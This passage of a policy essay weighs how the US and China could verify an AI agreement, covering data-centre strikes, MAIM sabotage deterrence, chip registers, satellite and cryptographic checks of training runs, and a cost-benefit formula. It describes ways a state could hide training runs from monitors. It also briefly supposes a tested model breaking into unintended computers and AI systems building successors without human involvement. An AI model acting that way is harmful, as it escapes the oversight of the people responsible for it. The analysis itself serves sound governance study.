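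Iran found these buildings without a treaty register. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centres it has, but Mike Chapple, an information technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that such facilities are enormous and hard to hide. A register of addresses would therefore give an attacker little new information about the largest sites, but more about small data centres in ordinary buildings, which monitors would want to include to catch training runs split across sites.

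Information about what the chips are doing would be more dangerous. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that classified government work stays in facilities used only by the United States, although some contractors' data might have been affected. The Guards may have been wrong, or may have chosen the explanation afterwards. If they gave their real reason, they attacked a commercial building because of what they believed was running inside. A monitor's report could confirm such a belief or show that a site was purely civilian.

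Advance declarations would also reveal the timing of training runs. A rival that knew a run's start date and size could estimate when it would finish, and choose to attack when the loss would be greatest. Schelling had the same worry about inspectors and grounded bombers. Laboratories can reduce the loss by saving copies of a model during training, but they would still need somewhere to continue the run.

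### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The Iranian strikes were part of a wider war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states might attack data centres specifically to stop AI projects. They expected a great power to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, as a threat to its survival, and to respond with sabotage ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes. If countries knew this, they might hold back. The three men called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

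Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the challenger:

1. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.
2. China would therefore sabotage American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months.
3. The United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

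He puts the chance of the first at about 70 percent, and of each later step at about 60 percent if the earlier ones hold, so the chance that they all hold is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely.

Monitoring matters at every step because a country can respond only to what it detects. Arnold thinks both countries would have a poor view of each other's progress. Chips and data centres reveal little about advances in algorithms, and progress could come too suddenly for spies to follow. A country that missed a breakthrough could end up dominated, so it would be tempted to act on weak evidence. Its rival, expecting this, might strike first. Arnold adds that spies sent to measure a rival's progress could also steal the methods behind it, which would speed up the race that monitoring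 was meant to slow.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, escalate in small steps, and let each other verify what is happening. Their reply is fair to anyone who assumes there would be no such dangers without the proposal, but it doesn't show that announcing a policy of sabotage would make the race safer than restraint without such a policy.

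Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage could still push a rival away from the most dangerous methods, above all AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. It would also force the rival to spend money on protection. These effects would be useful, but they are less than the mutual restraint the name suggests.

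Critics also doubt that anyone could set a red line early enough. David Abecassis argued that fully automated AI research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections are for months or years, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. They point out that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified what would trigger retaliation. The comparison is imperfect because everyone can tell when a power grid has failed.

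Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, the threat would depend entirely on missiles, with no milder step to try first. Perhaps for this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries against hardening their projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

That advice conflicts with what a country would need to accept monitoring safely. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal fails if the monitoring state can gain too much by exploiting its access. A data centre that is open to inspection and deliberately easy to sabotage would give that state much to exploit. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking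 it would achieve little. Monitoring would then reveal less information of military value, though a rival might also lose the ability to stop a violation.

Some proposed agreements would include enforcement by military attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI notes that this assumes others can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. Under such an agreement, evidence of a violation would by design also serve as targeting information, so a false alarm could kill people.

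Monitoring might equally remove the reason to attack. Delaney argues that without confidence in each other's compliance, both countries would feel pressure to break out first, and that sound verification would make cooperation more stable. Neither possibility has been tested yet. Iran's strikes show that a state will attack commercial data centres in wartime, but Iran said it meant to hurt the American military, not to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

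### Tests that could do damage

A government warned of a large training run would want to know what the new model could do. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring that models be tested, before wide release, for whether they make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. Such tests carry a risk that counting missiles does not, because testers generally have to let a model try to break into computers to find out whether it can, while an inspector can measure a missile without launching it.

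Scher and Thiergart describe other difficulties in letting one country test another's models. The testers must be sure they have received the right model, each side must keep its secrets from the other, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to measure. If the testers set up a test badly, the model might also reach computers nobody meant it to attack.

The effect of such an accident on an agreement is conjecture. If an American model broke into a Chinese company during a test required by the agreement, China would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident, espionage or the start of a sabotage campaign. The testers' records would be the best evidence of an accident, but they might also show China how the model carried out the attack.

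## Weighing the risks and benefits for an AI agreement

A government that accepts monitoring gives up some secrecy to learn more about its rival. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on the monitoring method. The methods ready today either miss a lot or reveal a lot to outsiders, and those designed to reveal very little are mostly unfinished.

### Six designs compared

The table compares six designs for the reference case, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. The readiness column draws mainly on ratings by Scher and Thiergart, by Baker and colleagues, and by Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The timings are inferences from how each method works.

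| Design | What it detects | How soon | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centres and heavy electricity use | During construction or early in a run | Locations and activity, much of it already visible | Ready for large sites, but can't reliably identify training |
| Chip register | Chips missing from declared sites | At the next count | Addresses, owners and total computing power | Under a year |
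| Location checks | Chips that have moved | At the next signal | Rough position | Two to four years, as estimated in 2024 |
| Attested training logs | False accounts of what chips did | During the run if monitors check continuously | Little if the equipment is secure, code and weights if it isn't | One to five years or more |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips, tampering and changed wiring | On the day of a visit, or continuously with cameras | Layout, security and other work in the building | Ready for counting chips |
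| Outside evaluators in laboratories | Dangerous abilities and perhaps undeclared projects | Possibly before training ends | Models, methods and plans | Pilots exist, but not between rivals |

Satellite monitoring exposes the least because the satellites would be overhead anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can't reliably detect data centres below about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, three sites of that size could together complete a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days. A government could also try to put a data centre underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes the feasibility of training large models at underwater sites as unclear. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build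 them, so a government that hired one would risk a leak from the company's staff.

A chip register works best for new chips, because few companies can make them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all the most advanced processors. Older chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch searched public sources for large sites, so a government could do better. Still, even a million unregistered chips could carry out about 33 runs of 10^26 operations at the same time.

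*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would gather chips into declared sites and forbid interference with national technical means. Gathering the chips would make them easier to count but would give an attacker fewer and more valuable targets. Baker and colleagues answer a similar worry about declaring who owns large clusters by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because both countries also had submarines that could retaliate if the bases were destroyed, whereas a country might have no spare data centres.

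Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because inspectors there would be more likely to see unrelated secrets. They also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers, so that a power meter measures only AI work. Separate buildings can't protect military work that runs on the same chips as civilian work. But following the advice costs much less before construction than afterwards, so governments could benefit from adopting it even without an agreement.

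Outside evaluators could learn things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. An evaluator from a rival country would be far harder to accept. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see secret code could live on site and have limited contact with home. If the field moved quickly, what they learned might be out of date within months or a couple of years.

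No single design covers everything, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, three independent layers would together have a 66 percent chance, and four would have a 76 percent chance. In practice the layers would share some weaknesses. For example, a government strict enough to stop its engineers from talking to inspectors would probably also be harder to spy on.

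Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, and large models have involved many people who could report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. These methods would become less effective if AI took over more of the research.

### Checking a training run without seeing it

Cryptographic methods are meant to let a company prove what its chips did while keeping its code and model secret. Scher and Thiergart describe the parts of a procedure that could work like this:

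1. During training, the company saves regular snapshots of the model, along with the code and data needed to get from one snapshot to the next.
2. It gives the monitors a cryptographic commitment to these records, a short string that fixes their contents without revealing them.
3. The monitors choose some stretches of the run at random.
4. A computing centre that both sides trust repeats those stretches and compares the results with the snapshots.
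5. The centre reports only whether they match.

Suppose a company divides its run into 1,000 stretches and lies about 50 of them. Repeating 50 stretches chosen at random would have about a 93 percent chance of including at least one of the false ones. That is also the chance of catching the company if repeating a false stretch always exposes it, but Baker and colleagues warn that a company might pass the test with fake results it never computed.

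A true account of one training run doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a company might honestly declare 10^25 operations when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. A company that was cheating could claim that forbidden work was this kind of repetition. Monitors therefore also need to add up the chips' working time and check that too little is left over for a second large run.

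The trusted centre is the hardest part to build. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitors supply and guard the computers while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. Building the checks into the AI chips would make the centre unnecessary, but those chips have a poor security record. In 2024, researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

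*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the chips inside. The method doesn't establish whether the declared work is allowed, and it can't find undeclared computers.

A simpler option limits what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing them into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Chips answering questions in text need to send only words in and out. Chips training one model together usually have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, one exchange would take 40 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and about 185 days at one megabit a second. Inspectors could check the cables and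 switches without seeing any code.

The limit has weaknesses. Compressing each correction to a single bit would cut the 185 days to about 12, and new training methods might need fewer exchanges. Slow connections would also obstruct lawful work with images and video. A country that decided to leave the agreement could quickly rewire its chips.

Advocates and sceptics of AI verification disagree mainly about how much can be done without these methods. Scher and Thiergart think that with strong political will, countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors can make up for missing technology if governments let them see more. Ansari finds that the methods an international treaty would need most are the least mature. He cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread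 widely. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough to control.

Neither side can cite trials against a government that was trying to cheat. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the data centre operators were cooperating. He found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that the problems of verification make one another worse. The argument runs as follows:

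1. A country fears what its rival could infer from monitoring, so it limits the data it provides.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the country is complying.
3. Politicians and officials whose support the agreement needs cite this doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring.
5. More intrusive monitoring increases the original fear, and the country limits access again.

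Better AI can speed up the loop because it helps monitors find secrets as well as violations. More efficient training methods make it even less certain what a training run below the threshold can produce.

Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment should separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A technical body would test each method before it is used to see how much it leaks when monitors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other information. The speed limit on connections is a fairly good example of filterability, because a cable shows whether chips can train together but very little about what they are computing. An information barrier similarly separates information about compliance from other information about a warhead.

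He doesn't claim that this would end the loop. One study has measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but its results don't show that a whole agreement could be protected against a hostile government. No filter can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. Politicians would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

But the loop need not run out of control. Suppose each demand for access leads to restrictions that create half as much doubt as the demand was meant to settle. Each demand is then half the size of the one before, and together they total twice the first. If the restrictions create 90 percent as much doubt, the total is ten times the first demand. The demands fail to shrink only if the restrictions create as much doubt as the demands were meant to settle. These figures are invented, but they show that the outcome depends on how much assurance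 each measure provides relative to the secrecy lost.

Monitoring disputes escalated in some historical cases, and in others governments settled or avoided them. Iraq's concealment led to more intrusive inspections, which gave Saddam Hussein more reason to obstruct them. At Votkinsk, experts settled the dispute over the X-ray machine in less than a month because the two governments had already agreed what it should show. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except those they couldn't agree how to inspect. Satellites later reduced American doubts about Soviet silos without any new access.

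An AI agreement would be more likely to avoid the loop if governments settled in advance how large a hidden run monitors must be able to find, and how quickly. Daley recommends running joint tests before positions harden, having them repeated independently, and publishing the ranges of uncertainty. Critics could still raise real defects, but they would need tested evidence to justify new demands. He cites as a precedent the international group of scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

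### A break-even calculation

Monitoring is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let p be the chance that a country breaks the agreement, and let d be the increase in the chance of detecting this. Let a be the share of the harm that detection averts, H the harm from an undetected breach, q the added chance of a serious leak or attack, and L the harm that would do. If monitoring doesn't change the chance of a breach, it pays when

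p × d × a × H > q × L

Suppose, for example, that the chance of a breach is 20 percent, monitoring raises the chance of detection from 30 to 70 percent, and detection averts half the harm. If H is the harm from a breach, monitoring reduces the expected harm by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × H, or 4 percent of H. If a leak or attack would be as harmful as a breach, monitoring is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4 percentage points to the chance of one. An added risk of 1 percent a year would exceed that limit over five years.

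The result changes a great deal if countries cheat less because they expect to be caught.

| Assumptions | Highest added risk at which monitoring pays |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4 points |
| Monitoring also halves the chance of a breach, to 10% | 10.5 points |
| Original example, but detection averts only a tenth of the harm | 0.8 points |
| Detection averts a tenth of the harm, and a breach is five times as harmful as a leak | 4 points |
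| Detection averts a tenth of the harm, but monitoring halves the chance of a breach | 10.1 points |

A longer-lasting lead in AI makes a breach more harmful, which favours monitoring. But it also makes late detection less useful, because the side that cheated may already have an advantage that nobody can take away. In the table's fourth row, these two effects cancel out.

Most of the value in the last row comes from deterrence, but a lasting lead could weaken that too. A government that expected to become far stronger than its rivals would be less afraid of being caught afterwards. Monitoring would then deter cheating only if it exposed a run early enough for others to stop it.

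The calculation leaves out false alarms, which would lower all these limits. It also counts only the risk that monitoring adds, which is smaller if spies could already steal a company's models.

The two countries might reach different answers because leaks and breaches would harm them to different degrees. Suppose a leak would be twice as harmful as a breach for the leading country, but only half as harmful for its rival. In the original example, the leader could accept less than 2 points of added risk and the rival up to 8. Only the rival could accept a measure that added 3 points.

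### How AI differs from missiles

Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed a missile, but they can't be sure that a country that deletes a model hasn't kept a copy of the weights. An AI agreement therefore has to catch a forbidden training run before it finishes. Inspectors who came every three months might arrive near the end of a 96-day run. Daley wants chips that report during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market. A leak of the weights is just as hard to undo, because a rival that steals them can copy them too.

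Missile treaties limited the weapons themselves or their launchers. An AI agreement would limit computation, which is a less direct measure, and governments would have to lower the threshold as training became more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Monitoring declared sites and new chips should work for longer. Baker and colleagues accept that an agreement couldn't hold back a given ability forever, but they think verification could give governments time to understand new models and prepare defences before others can build such models.

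Governments owned the missiles covered by earlier arms control agreements and could decide which secrets to give up, but private companies own most of the secrets in AI. A leak could help their competitors as well as a foreign army, and companies might oppose an agreement that their government wanted. Laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would also do much of the monitoring, although each has different secrets to protect.

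The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to deter the other, so neither gave up a decisive advantage by accepting limits. The leader in AI might be giving up such an advantage, and Daley accepts that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint. The leader might still accept monitoring if it doubted that its lead would last or feared what a desperate rival would do.

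Some differences make AI easier to monitor. Belfield notes that the nuclear goods covered by export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. If inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can also ask its owner to cut the power and then check that the chips have stopped. That would be expensive, but it would let the two sides resolve a doubt without revealing any code.

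### What governments and laboratories agreed in 2026

In September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help after an accident like the break-in imagined earlier. It lets officials ask questions, but not check the answers inside the other country's data centres.

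AI companies have offered more access, though not to foreign governments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that month that laboratories take in outside evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could notice a dangerous model before its release, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by American companies. As one compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

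On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described it as voluntary. An auditor might see a company's records, but the accord gives China no right to see them and does not apply to Chinese companies.

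These steps carry little of the risk in the break-even calculation because they give a rival almost no access, but that also means they provide little evidence about whether a rival is complying. Export controls may offer an earlier chance to test more demanding methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks such as live video tours of data centres, in which an auditor tells the operator where to point the camera. It rates the tours as relatively well established but also relatively invasive. A buyer who wants American chips has a reason to accept the intrusion, and the tours would show how much an auditor learns besides the chips' location.
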